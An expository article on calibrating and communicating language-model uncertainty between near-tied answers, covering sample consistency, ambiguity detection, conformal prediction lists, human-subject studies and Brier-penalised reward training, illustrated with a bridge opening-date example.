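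The effect is stronger in larger models. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, consistency fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and so spreads its replies over more of them.

They call the damage to existing methods a collapse, which seems too strong for this model. Consistency ranks a right answer above a wrong one 80.2% of the time on single-answer questions and 75.3% of the time on the full mixture, where it is the best of the 15 methods. The confidence figures are a bigger problem, because anyone who reads 35.9% as the chance of being right will badly underestimate a model that is right 61.7% of the time.

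### Adding up confidence over several answers

Wang and colleagues address this by adding confidence over all the sampled answers instead of looking only at the leading one. A simple version adds the shares of every answer above some threshold. If a model asked for a headache drug outputs acetaminophen in six of 20 samples and ibuprofen in twelve, the total is 90%, a sensible confidence in either answer because both drugs are correct.

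For the bridge, the same sum overstates confidence in a single year. With a threshold of 25%, it adds 42% and 40% to get 82%, which is a reasonable confidence for the answer "1931 or 1932" but almost twice the right figure for "1931". Conformal methods, which build such lists, fit the threshold on questions with known answers. Without a threshold, the total is always 100%, and Wang and colleagues found that it ranked answers no better than chance.

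The recommended version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to each sampled reply. An answer counts each time it is sampled, so the total can exceed 1 and isn't a probability. On the full mixture, this method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76.7% of the time, slightly better than the 75.3% for consistency. On 500 single-answer questions from another dataset, it did slightly worse than consistency, at 75.6% against 78.0%.

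This version can also treat rival guesses as knowledge. Suppose each answer has only one wording. An answer with probability p then appears about 20p times in 20 samples and adds p to the score each time, for a total of 20p². A model that always gives the same answer scores 20. An even split between Perl and Reines scores 10, and so does an even split between two rival years, at least one of which must be wrong. The bridge question scores about 7. A request for any one of a dozen firms scores less than 2 if the probability is spread evenly over the twelve correct names. The method would therefore rate a 42% guess about the date as more reliable than a firm name that is certain to be right.

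On MACE's single-answer questions, the method did about as well as consistency, so this doesn't seem to hurt much on average. But most of the questions in that average may not involve a close contest. When candidates are nearly tied, the developer has to find out whether they are compatible before adding anything up.

### Checking whether both candidates can be true

One way is to write each candidate as a full sentence and ask a model whether both sentences can be true. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932" contradict each other if the bridge has one opening date. "Perl won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Reines won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics" are compatible because the prize can be shared. A model can often get this right even when it can't identify the correct candidate, but it needs some background knowledge. Without the information that a Nobel Prize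 can be shared, it would wrongly treat the sentences about Perl and Reines as contradictory.

Two answers that seem to conflict can also both be right if the question is ambiguous. If a bridge opened to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1932, either year could answer "When did the bridge open?" *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends generating the possible readings directly, because a model's answers can vary due to gaps in its knowledge as well as ambiguity in the question. The developer can then make the question more specific and sample again. If the answers to "When did the bridge first carry any traffic?" still split evenly between 1931 and 1932, the ambiguity between trains and cars doesn't explain the split.

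This check is worth doing even when the samples agree. Goloburda and colleagues found that ambiguous questions produced lower uncertainty scores than questions the models got wrong, because the models settled on one reading. Some models did better when asked to state their confidence, so this method may help spot unclear questions even though it is poor at ranking answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty scores. Its method needs training questions that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear, which many subjects lack.

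Some researchers look for ambiguity inside the network instead. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) recorded the network's internal activity on pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear. The average difference between the two gave them a "direction" for ambiguity. Pushing the activity along that direction made models more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, but it was larger for sentences that really were ambiguous.

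The same push can create false doubts. In one example, it led a model to call "the current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous, although "current" settles who is meant. Nikas and colleagues also used the directions to guide further training, which cut one measure of calibration error from 0.54 to 0.09 on a set of open-ended questions. Ordinary training cut it to 0.13 and training with random directions to 0.14, so most of the gain came from the training itself. They acknowledge that they didn't separate ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty, so developers can't yet use this work to tell whether a split between two years comes from the question or from the model's ignorance.

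### Are sample shares beliefs?

All of this assumes that the shares are evidence of the model's state. A skeptic could reply that they only measure what the model writes. A student who guesses C on every multiple-choice question she can't answer is consistent, but she doesn't believe that the answer is C. Similarly, a model that nearly always names a carrot when asked for a vegetable is still confident that a potato is one.

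The best evidence against the skeptic comes from base models, which have been trained only on raw text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When base models answered directly, the most common answer's share of the responses closely matched how often that answer was right.

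Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation. Suppose a model gave its top answer a 70% share on a group of questions but was right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by lowering that share, and training tends to make such easy improvements. This requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments. If they are right, the shares behave as we expect degrees of belief to in at least one respect, because they track the chance of being right.

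But this result doesn't extend to most of the systems people use. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the match broke down after reinforcement learning turned a base model into an assistant, and also when a model reasoned step by step before answering. In the second case, the model can't easily predict its answer before working through the problem. The result is also about the most common answer over many questions, so even for a base model it wouldn't show that 1932 has a 40% chance of being right.

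Post-training can also hide a tie. If it concentrates probability on one answer, as Puri and colleagues argue it often does, a model that was once split between 1931 and 1932 may now produce 1931 in 97 of 100 samples. Further training can restore lost alternatives. A developer who still has the base model can also sample it for comparison, although a difference between the two models might mean that post-training taught the model the correct date.

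Kim and Kang's results give the skeptic a stronger argument. A belief about a bridge shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for a "best guess". If the same answer has a 15% share after one prompt and a 73% share after another, it is hard to say either figure is the model's real degree of belief. It seems more accurate to treat a share as the model's tendency to give an answer under certain conditions.

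Mentioning a second year is justified when the model could easily have given it instead, because the reader then has good reason to check the date, whether or not the model "believes" anything. Agreement between samples is much weaker evidence that the reader can skip the check, since post-training, a single choice of wording or a consistently repeated error can all produce it.

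## Building a list of candidates with a guaranteed hit rate

Once a developer has the answer distribution for the bridge, they must still decide which years the reply should name. They could list every year that appears in at least 20% of the samples, but they wouldn't know how often such lists contain the right answer. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to choose the cutoff, and comes with a mathematical guarantee about *coverage*, the share of questions on which the list contains a correct answer.

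Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The general form requires retraining the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical with a large language model. A common variant, split conformal prediction, requires no retraining, only a set of calibration questions that have known answers and weren't in the training data.

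### Fitting the threshold

Suppose the developer has 99 calibration questions about opening dates and accepts an error rate of 10%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses a model's probabilities. With sample shares instead of those probabilities, the procedure has four steps.

1. Sample the model 100 times on each calibration question and find the share of samples that give the correct answer.
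2. Subtract that share from 1 to get a score for how badly the correct answer fits the samples. A correct date that appears in 97 samples scores 0.03, and one that never appears scores 1.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new question, score every candidate in the same way and list those at or below the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.65, a candidate needs at least 35% of the samples to get on the list. For the bridge, 1931 (0.58) and 1932 (0.60) score below 0.65, while 1934 (0.90) and 1958 (0.92) score above it, so the reply is "1931 or 1932".

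The position of the threshold in the sorted scores is

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the error rate, n is the number of calibration questions and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. With 100 calibration questions the formula gives 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st score. Rounding down to the 90th, as a formula in Yang and Liu (2025), *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, would do, guarantees only 89.1%. With fewer than nine calibration questions, k is larger than n, and the only list that meets the 90% target is one that names every possible answer.

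Yang and Liu also tested whether sample shares could replace the model's own probabilities, which many commercial systems hide. They drew 20 samples per question from six open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, one of the four sets, an uncertainty score based on shares was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 67.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% for a score based on probabilities. The average error rate of their lists stayed within the target in all eight subjects they checked.

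### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration questions and the new question was equally likely. Questions drawn at random from a single pool satisfy this assumption.

Give the new question a score as well, based on its correct answer, which exists even though the developer doesn't know it. There are now 100 scores. By exchangeability, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (with equal scores ranked at random), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case at most 89 calibration scores rank below it, so it can't exceed the 90th lowest calibration score. That score is the threshold, so the correct answer is on the list. In general,

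P(the list contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A weak model can reach the same coverage as a strong one, but its lists will usually be longer, a pattern Yang and Liu saw in their tests. The guarantee alone doesn't make a list useful, since a list of every year since 1800 would also have excellent coverage of bridge dates.

### What the 90% refers to

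The guarantee is an average over all questions. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions are about famous bridges, and the lists contain the right year for 98% of them. The other 20 are about obscure bridges, and the lists contain the right year for only 58% of them. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised, but it is much lower for someone who asks about an obscure bridge.

In the running example, the model's own shares for the two years add up to 82%. A reply of "I'm 90% sure it was 1931 or 1932" would overstate the model's confidence by 8 points, and the 90% would be based only on how the method does on other questions. Hullman and colleagues point out that published work sometimes makes this mistake by describing conformal lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. People misread 95% confidence intervals in the same way. It would be accurate to say on a help page that about nine in ten of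 the system's lists contain the right date.

The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration questions. A developer normally fits the threshold once, and an unlucky set of questions can make it too low. The threshold's long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points with 99 calibration questions and by about 1 point with 999.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each question separately, but Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can provide this without assumptions about how the data arise. A compromise is to divide the calibration questions into groups and fit a threshold for each. One group could contain the questions on which the two leading answers are within 10 points of each other. The 90% guarantee would then apply to near-ties as a class, which is much closer to what someone asking about the bridge wants to know. If the model does worse on near-ties,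 their threshold will be higher, and a threshold of 0.90 would add 1934 to the bridge list. However, each group needs its own calibration questions, perhaps another 99.

### Ties at the threshold and longer lists

If two years have exactly 35 samples each, both score 0.65. The rule keeps scores at or below the threshold of 0.65, so both years stay on the list. A rule that kept only scores below the threshold would drop both and break the guarantee, because the proof counts a score equal to the threshold as a success. Such ties will be fairly common when every share is a whole number of hundredths.

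The method handles near-ties less well. With 36 samples for 1931 and 34 for 1932, the list contains only 1931, even though random variation could easily produce a two-sample gap. The developer can fix this by adding any candidate whose share of the samples is within, say, 10 percentage points of one already on the list. The guarantee still holds because adding answers can't reduce coverage.

The simple score also can't produce long lists. Three answers can't each have 35% of the samples, so with this threshold a list never names more than two. If the samples spread over 20 years at about 5% each, the list is empty. The system could then say "I don't know", but sometimes a longer list would be more useful.

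Adaptive methods produce lists whose length varies more with the model's uncertainty. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) starts from a version that ranks the answers by share and scores each one by the total share of the answers ahead of it. For the bridge, the scores are 0 for 1931, 0.42 for 1932, 0.82 for 1934 and 0.92 for 1958. If the threshold is 0.80, the reply is again "1931 or 1932". A model with 97% of its samples on 1931 would name only that year, and one that spread its samples evenly over 20 years would name about 17 of them.

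This score can separate two tied answers. If 1931 and 1932 both had 41 samples, the program would have to put one of them first. That one would score 0 and the other 0.41, so a threshold of 0.30 would arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, define a score that avoids this by adding up the shares of all answers at least as likely as the candidate, including the candidate itself. Both years then score 0.82, so the list contains either both or neither.

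### When users ask different questions

If the developer calibrates on famous bridges and users ask about village bridges, the calibration questions and the users' questions are no longer exchangeable. Correct answers will more often score above the threshold, and coverage will fall below 90% without warning. A new version of the model or a change to the prompt can have the same effect, because it changes the sample shares. The developer should then refit the threshold.

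Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, fitted a threshold for 95% coverage on ordinary photographs and applied it to photographs with added blur, snow or frost. Coverage tended to stay around 80% on the altered images, but the lists became much longer. For hard images, the median length rose from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the alteration.

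Kotla and Kotla report a milder effect for lists of possible next words. When they fitted a threshold on question-answering text and applied it to Wikipedia passages, coverage fell only from 89.7% to 88.4%, and refitting the threshold brought it back to 90.1%. Their results need some caution, though, because coverage was 72.3% when they lowered the model's temperature to 0.05. The guarantee holds at any temperature if the developer refits the threshold, as their algorithm prescribes, so something in their procedure seems to depart from the theory.

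A shift has two main remedies. A developer who knows how the new questions differ can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble them. Otherwise, they can keep adjusting the threshold as they see which lists missed the correct answer, but only if someone keeps supplying the correct answers.

### When the correct answer is never sampled

In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is always one of the options, but for an open question the candidates come from the model's own samples, which may not include it. If the bridge actually opened in 1933, no threshold can put 1933 on the list, because none of the 100 samples gave that year.

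A developer can give a missing answer the worst possible score, 1. If at least ten of the 99 calibration questions have a missing answer, the 90th score is also 1. The theorem is still true, but it then describes a list of every conceivable year, including those the model never gave. Users see only the sampled years, and the coverage of that shorter list can be well below 90%.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lowest error rate that is achievable:

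lowest error rate = m / (n + 1)

where m is the number of calibration questions on which no sample is correct. If m is 15 and n is 99, the result is 15%, so a developer can't promise 90% coverage. Their rule for fitting the threshold also allows for the new question being a miss, which adds 1 to the count. In this example, the strictest target it can meet is therefore 16%.

The experiments tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including general knowledge, medicine and finance. Each set had 4,000 questions, with 20 samples per question. Coverage matched or exceeded its target when the target error rate was above the estimated minimum, but usually fell short when it was below. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns.

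Azizi calls the same limit the "matchability ceiling". Coverage can't exceed the share of questions that have a correct answer among the samples. He had each model rephrase or clarify a question in five ways and answer each version ten times. The main experiment used three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and six sets of short questions, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives coverage and average list length for three of the sets.

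| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1%, 1.8 answers | 81.1%, 2.3 answers | 67.8%, 1.7 answers |
| PopQA | 53.3%, 1.7 answers | 48.7%, 3.6 answers | 37.3%, 1.9 answers |
| SimpleQA | 36.7%, 1.8 answers | 34.0%, 2.3 answers | 20.7%, 1.7 answers |

Only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set reached 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18, coverage equaled the ceiling set by the sampled answers, so choosing differently among them could not have improved it. The short lists are also misleading. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's lists averaged fewer than two answers, which suggests moderate uncertainty, but almost two-thirds of the lists were wrong.

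A larger model helped only a little. Across all six question sets, the share of questions with a correct sampled answer rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. Neither paper tested the leading commercial models of 2026, which probably have a higher ceiling. But even a model with far broader knowledge will lack some facts, so developers should measure the ceiling before promising a hit rate.

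Both papers use sentence similarity to help decide whether two answers match. As with grouping samples, this is risky for dates, and mistaken matches would overstate coverage and make the lists look shorter. Li and colleagues also recommend merging answers whose similarity exceeds 0.9 to reduce repeats in the lists. For dates, this could delete 1932 as a near-duplicate of 1931, and the reply would then omit the tie it should report.

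Some earlier methods avoid the ceiling by calibrating only on questions where the model sampled a correct answer. The guarantee then holds only for such questions, and a user can't tell whether hers is one of them. Kotla and Kotla give a lower bound on coverage across all questions of (1 − α) × p, where p is the probability that the candidates include the truth. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, that is 0.9 × 36.7%, or only 33%.

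Azizi tried to predict from a question's wording whether the model would sample a correct answer. Average coverage was 74% among the questions his classifier accepted, compared with 65% for all questions. The method raised coverage by selecting easier questions, without improving any individual list, and coverage still fell short of 90%. His theorem explains why: if 20% of the accepted questions still have no correct sample, coverage among them can't exceed 80%.

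He also tested a detector that uses the samples to warn when the correct answer may be missing. For the bridge, the reply would become something like "1931, 1932 or some other year". The combined success rate was 92.4%, counting a warning as a success whenever the answer really was missing. The detector warned on 45.9% of questions, and 56.9% of its warnings were right. Two competing rules warned on about 85% and 88% of questions, which would make their warnings nearly meaningless. Including the detector's warning seems more honest than promising 90% for the list alone, though a reader should know that "some other year" is a serious possibility. Conformal methods can also work on a single answer, by removing or weakening its doubtful claims until what remains is likely to be true.

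### Do people decide better with a list?

Most of the experiments with people have used images. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) found in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* that lists helped people but could become very large. Each group had only 15 people, and the researchers picked the images by hand, so the coverage guarantee didn't apply.

Zhang and colleagues compared showing people a list with showing them a single answer. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top label, its top ten labels or a conformal list, and could choose a different label. People without help were right 41% of the time. The table shows accuracy for the other groups, including results for some types of image. The two columns for hard images cover only those with shorter conformal lists, which averaged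 8 labels for ordinary images and 30 for altered ones.

| Help | All images | Easy, altered | Hard, ordinary | Hard, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 63% | 89.6% | 55.6% | 16.9% |
| Top ten labels | 64% | 85.7% | 64.5% | 36.3% |
| Conformal list | 66% | 79.5% | 74.2% | 45.1% |

The conformal list has a small overall advantage, which depends on the mix of images; Zhang and colleagues used a mix in which 12 of every 16 were altered. On easy images, the model's first choice was right and extra labels only hindered people. On hard images, the first choice was often wrong, and a single label could be worse than no help, where people got 23.6% in the last column. These results support naming one answer when the model has a clear and reliable leader, and several when it doesn't.

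Long lists also had drawbacks. On hard ordinary images with lists of about 51 labels, accuracy was only 52.8%. When people with conformal lists mislabeled ordinary images, the correct label was on the list 60% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the conformal lists lacked the model's probabilities, which came with the top label and the top ten.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varying the length of the list helps. The preregistered trial had 450 participants and three tasks: recognizing objects in briefly shown photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences. People got either no help, a fixed list of three options or a conformal list with about the same coverage. The conformal lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 options and led to higher accuracy than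 the fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. When the researchers made the conformal lists slightly longer, averaging 2.8 options instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

Much of this benefit came from cases where the conformal list contained only one option. That is evidence against always listing three answers, but it is little evidence about ties. The trial had no group that always saw a single answer. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than the people it was helping, so they would have done better on average by accepting it.

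A system can also force people to choose from the list. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted images into 16 categories. People who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also pick something else. The model was right 84.8% of the time and people without help were right 76.0% of the time, so it isn't surprising that people gained from deferring to the model.

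The restriction can harm someone who knows better. If a historian has seen a photograph of the opening ceremony dated 1934, a form that accepts only 1931 or 1932 forces her to enter a wrong date. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) examined this kind of harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* and found a trade-off between overall accuracy and the number of people the system leads into error. A chatbot's reply can't stop a reader from choosing another date, but she may not consider one if she takes "1931 or 1932" as exhaustive.

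Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a list doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so a rational reader would learn more from calibrated probabilities. In one simple strategy they describe, the reader treats every listed option as equally likely and ignores the rest. For the bridge, this barely distorts the comparison between the two years, since the model's shares within the pair are 51% and 49%. If the shares were 60% and 35%, the same "1931 or 1932" would hide a clear favorite. An unranked list therefore suits near-ties better than most other kinds of uncertainty. A list is more useful to readers who want to guard against the worst case, because they can choose an action that is acceptable whichever listed answer is true.

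*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a continuing gap between progress in conformal methods and their practical impact. It suggests the gap exists because people rarely want a prediction for its own sake and care more about how errors affect a decision. Someone ordering a plaque for the bridge needs one year, and if she gets a list, she still has to choose one.

The people in these experiments could also look at the image or read the comment, and the list helped them interpret what they saw. Someone who asks a chatbot for an opening date usually has no evidence of her own, so she can't choose between 1931 and 1932 by thinking about it. The list helps her only if she then checks a source.

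## Having the model state its own candidates and their probabilities

Drawing 100 samples takes a lot of compute to answer one question about a bridge, and "1931 or 1932" alone leaves out how likely each year is. It would be simpler for the model to write "1931 or 1932, about equally likely, less probably 1934" in a single reply. To do that faithfully, it has to describe the answers it would have given in other conversations, which it can't see. Nakkiran and colleagues' work on base models gives some reason to think this is possible, since their explanation requires that a model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing.

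### Checking a summary against the samples

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for such sentences, based on the idea that a good summary should be as useful as sampled answers for predicting what the model will answer next. The score comes from a fill-in-the-blank test.

1. Sample 50 answers to the question and, separately, get the summary.
2. Sample one more answer, such as "The bridge opened in 1932", and blank out a word.
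3. Show the summary to a second model, the judge, and record the probability it gives to each possible missing word.
4. Do the same with the 50 samples in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two predictions.
6. Repeat for the other words of that answer, skipping common ones like "the", and for 49 more fresh answers, then take the average.

The distance is roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn one prediction into the other. Suppose the blank is the year and the judge predicts in proportion to what it has read. After reading the samples, it gives 42% to 1931, 40% to 1932, 10% to 1934 and 8% to 1958. After reading "1931 or 1932, about equally likely, less probably 1934", it might give those years 45%, 45% and 10%, which is 8 points away. After reading an unhedged "1931", it would give that year 100%, which is 58 points away. The distance measures faithfulness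 because it doesn't depend on the true opening date.

To test the SelfReflect score, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good and bad summaries for 3,000 questions. When the bad summary had altered facts, the good one got the better score in 98.8% of pairs. A harder test used "almost-good" summaries, which were true to the samples but left out some possibilities and details. The good summary still got the better score 93.2% of the time. A model asked to grade the summaries directly picked the good one 47.3% of the time, slightly below chance.

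The SelfReflect score is less reliable at measuring how likely each option is, which matters most for a near-tie. When two summaries named the same options, one with percentages and one joined only by "or", the version with percentages scored better in 80.1% of pairs. A version with the likelihoods in words scored better in 72.8%. The score also has no penalty for length, so pasting all 50 samples into the reply would probably score very well. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend reporting summary length alongside the score.

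### What models write without help

They then tested 20 open models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,000 factual questions. The table shows scores for four of them, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Model | Most likely answer only | Asked for all possibilities | Asked to reason, then summarize | Given 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
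| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for a summary mostly made the reply less faithful than a single flat answer. A few of the smaller models improved, but only by a point or two. Reasoning models did no better, and a version of DeepSeek R1 worsened from 96 to 108.

The flat answer is harder to beat than it sounds, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer in every sample on half the questions, and a single answer is the ideal summary of those samples. The averages therefore don't show how these models do on near-ties alone.

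When the same Qwen model's samples all agreed, its reasoned summary still offered several answers about two-thirds of the time. When the samples differed, the summary did so about 85% of the time. Seeing several answers in the summary therefore raises a reader's estimate of the chance that the samples differ only slightly, from 46% to 52%.

Unfaithful lists can still be useful because they contain more guesses. The true answer appeared in 74.1% of the reasoned summaries and 71.3% of the flat answers. But a reader who takes "1931 or 1932" as a report on the model's state would be wrong about half the time.

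Training on examples didn't fix this. Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries. The model's scores improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same source, which suggests it memorized individual summaries without learning how to describe the spread of its own answers.

Showing the model its own samples and asking it to summarize them did work. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries were about as faithful as those written by people who saw the samples (88 against 90 on the questions that allowed a comparison). Generating ten samples and a summary took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single answer, which is acceptable for many uses. With only 10 or 20 samples, "about equally likely" is a rough description. None of this covers the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

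### Why training on one correct answer hides the others

Part of the difficulty probably comes from reinforcement learning. In the usual version, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely.

Suppose a model meets many questions like the one about the bridge, where its candidates have a 42%, 40%, 10% and 8% chance of being right. It is right 0.42² + 0.40² + 0.10² + 0.08² = 35% of the time if it answers in those proportions, and 42% of the time if it always gives the leading candidate. The highest reward therefore goes to a model that never mentions 1932. The same would be true if the leading candidate were ahead by only a hundredth of a point.

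When several answers are correct, each earns the same reward, but training can still favor one. The answer the model gives most often collects more reinforcement, so it becomes even more common. Li, Xu and colleagues identify another cause in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*. Developers normally rescale the rewards within each group of attempts to keep training stable, and this can amplify a few early successes over other valid answers.

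According to Puri and colleagues, 30 samples from a model with this training often contain only three or four distinct answers. This lack of variety also limits the method of feeding samples back, because a summary can't restore a candidate that no longer appears in the samples.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that guessing with false confidence costs something. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

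reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The subtracted part is the Brier penalty, a standard way of scoring probability forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence q, and it is zero when q equals p, so for any given answer the model scores best by stating its true confidence. The remaining terms simplify to p², which is largest for the most likely answer. For the bridge, "1931, 42% sure" scores 0.18 on average, "1932, 40% sure" scores 0.16, and "1931, 100% sure" scores −0.16.

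Like the Brier penalty, a logarithmic penalty encourages honest confidence, but it can be so large that giving a right answer stops being worthwhile. With it, an honest "1931, 42% sure" would score about −0.26 on average and "1066, 0% sure" would score 0, so the model would do better by naming a year that is certainly wrong. The Brier penalty prevents this because it can never exceed 1. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) does use a logarithmic rule, but its aim is to train the confidence that accompanies an answer.

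Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares ordinary training with training that uses their reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

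| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, this is a large improvement with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions, the error is still 21 points, too large for anyone to take "42%" at face value. A second model that Damani and colleagues trained only to judge the first one's answers did almost as well, with errors of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on others, but this approach requires running two large models.

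The new reward also made the model less likely to express high confidence in contradictory answers when asked the same question again, so a developer is less likely to see "1931, 90% sure" in one conversation and "1932, 90% sure" in the next. But even a perfect version of this model would reply "1931, 42% sure" without mentioning 1932.

### Rewarding a list

In March 2026, Puri and colleagues extended the method to several answers. (The paper later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Escaping the Mode*.) The model reasons once and then writes K different answers. In the simpler version, it receives 1 point for each correct answer. In the calibrated version it also attaches a confidence to each, and the reward is

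reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Each sum runs over the K answers. With K = 1 this is the earlier reward.

An answer with probability p contributes an expected

p − p(1 − p)/K − (q − p)²/K

As before, the best confidence is q = p, which makes an answer's contribution p − p(1 − p)/K. The slope is (K − 1 + 2p)/K. This is positive for any p above 0, so a likelier answer always contributes more. The best reply therefore names the K likeliest answers with honest confidences. With K = 3, the contributions for the bridge are 0.34 for 1931, 0.32 for 1932, 0.07 for 1934 and 0.06 for 1958. The model should write 1931 at 42%, 1932 at 40% and 1934 at 10%, which is nearly the same as the sentence at the start of this section.

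The answers have to differ, because otherwise the model could write 1931 three times and expect 1.02 points instead of 0.73. Puri and colleagues prevent this by canceling the whole reward if any answer is repeated. The model gets a separate reward for following the required format. For questions with only one correct answer, it loses that reward if its confidences add up to more than 100%.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

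They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks with K = 3. The medical task gives the model a patient's symptoms and history, and any diagnosis on a list of plausible ones counts as correct. The question-answering task is HotpotQA with one or both of the needed paragraphs missing, and each question has a single correct answer. The coding task asks for short programs, which can be written correctly in many ways.

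The table leaves out the confidences and compares three approaches. The first trains the model on single answers and samples it three times. The second asks the same model for three answers at once. The third trains the model to give three answers.

| Task | Approach | Correct answers per set | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Three samples | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
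| Medical | Asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Medical | Trained to give three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Questions | Three samples | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Questions | Asked for three | 0.23 | 17% | 551 |
| Questions | Trained to give three | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Coding | Three samples | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Coding | Asked for three | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| Coding | Trained to give three | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

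For the three samples, "first answer" means one of them picked at random. Puri and colleagues define the "correct answers" column as a share of the set, but the coding figures exceed 1, so it seems to be a count out of three. Small differences in the table probably aren't meaningful. On the question-answering task, the three samples contain 0.17 correct answers on average, but a random one of them is correct 19% of the time, and these figures can't both describe the same samples.

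On the medical task, the list contains more correct diagnoses, but its first entry is worse than the single answer. One test patient is a 61-year-old man with chest pain and a fever who is coughing up blood, and nine diagnoses, including tuberculosis, count as correct. The model trained on single answers answered tuberculosis. The model trained to give three listed pulmonary embolism first, which is incorrect, followed by pneumonia and tuberculosis, which are both correct.

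The fall from 50% to 42% matters to anyone who reads only the first line. It doesn't seem to come from the new training, since the old model's first answer was equally poor when it had to write three. A possible reason is that the reward ignores order, so it doesn't encourage the model to put its best answer first.

The question-answering task is most like the bridge example, because only one answer can be right. Training modestly raised the share of lists containing the right answer, from 23% to 27%, compared with simply asking for three answers. The coding results are the most impressive, but they have little to do with doubt about a fact, because a coding problem can have many correct programs.

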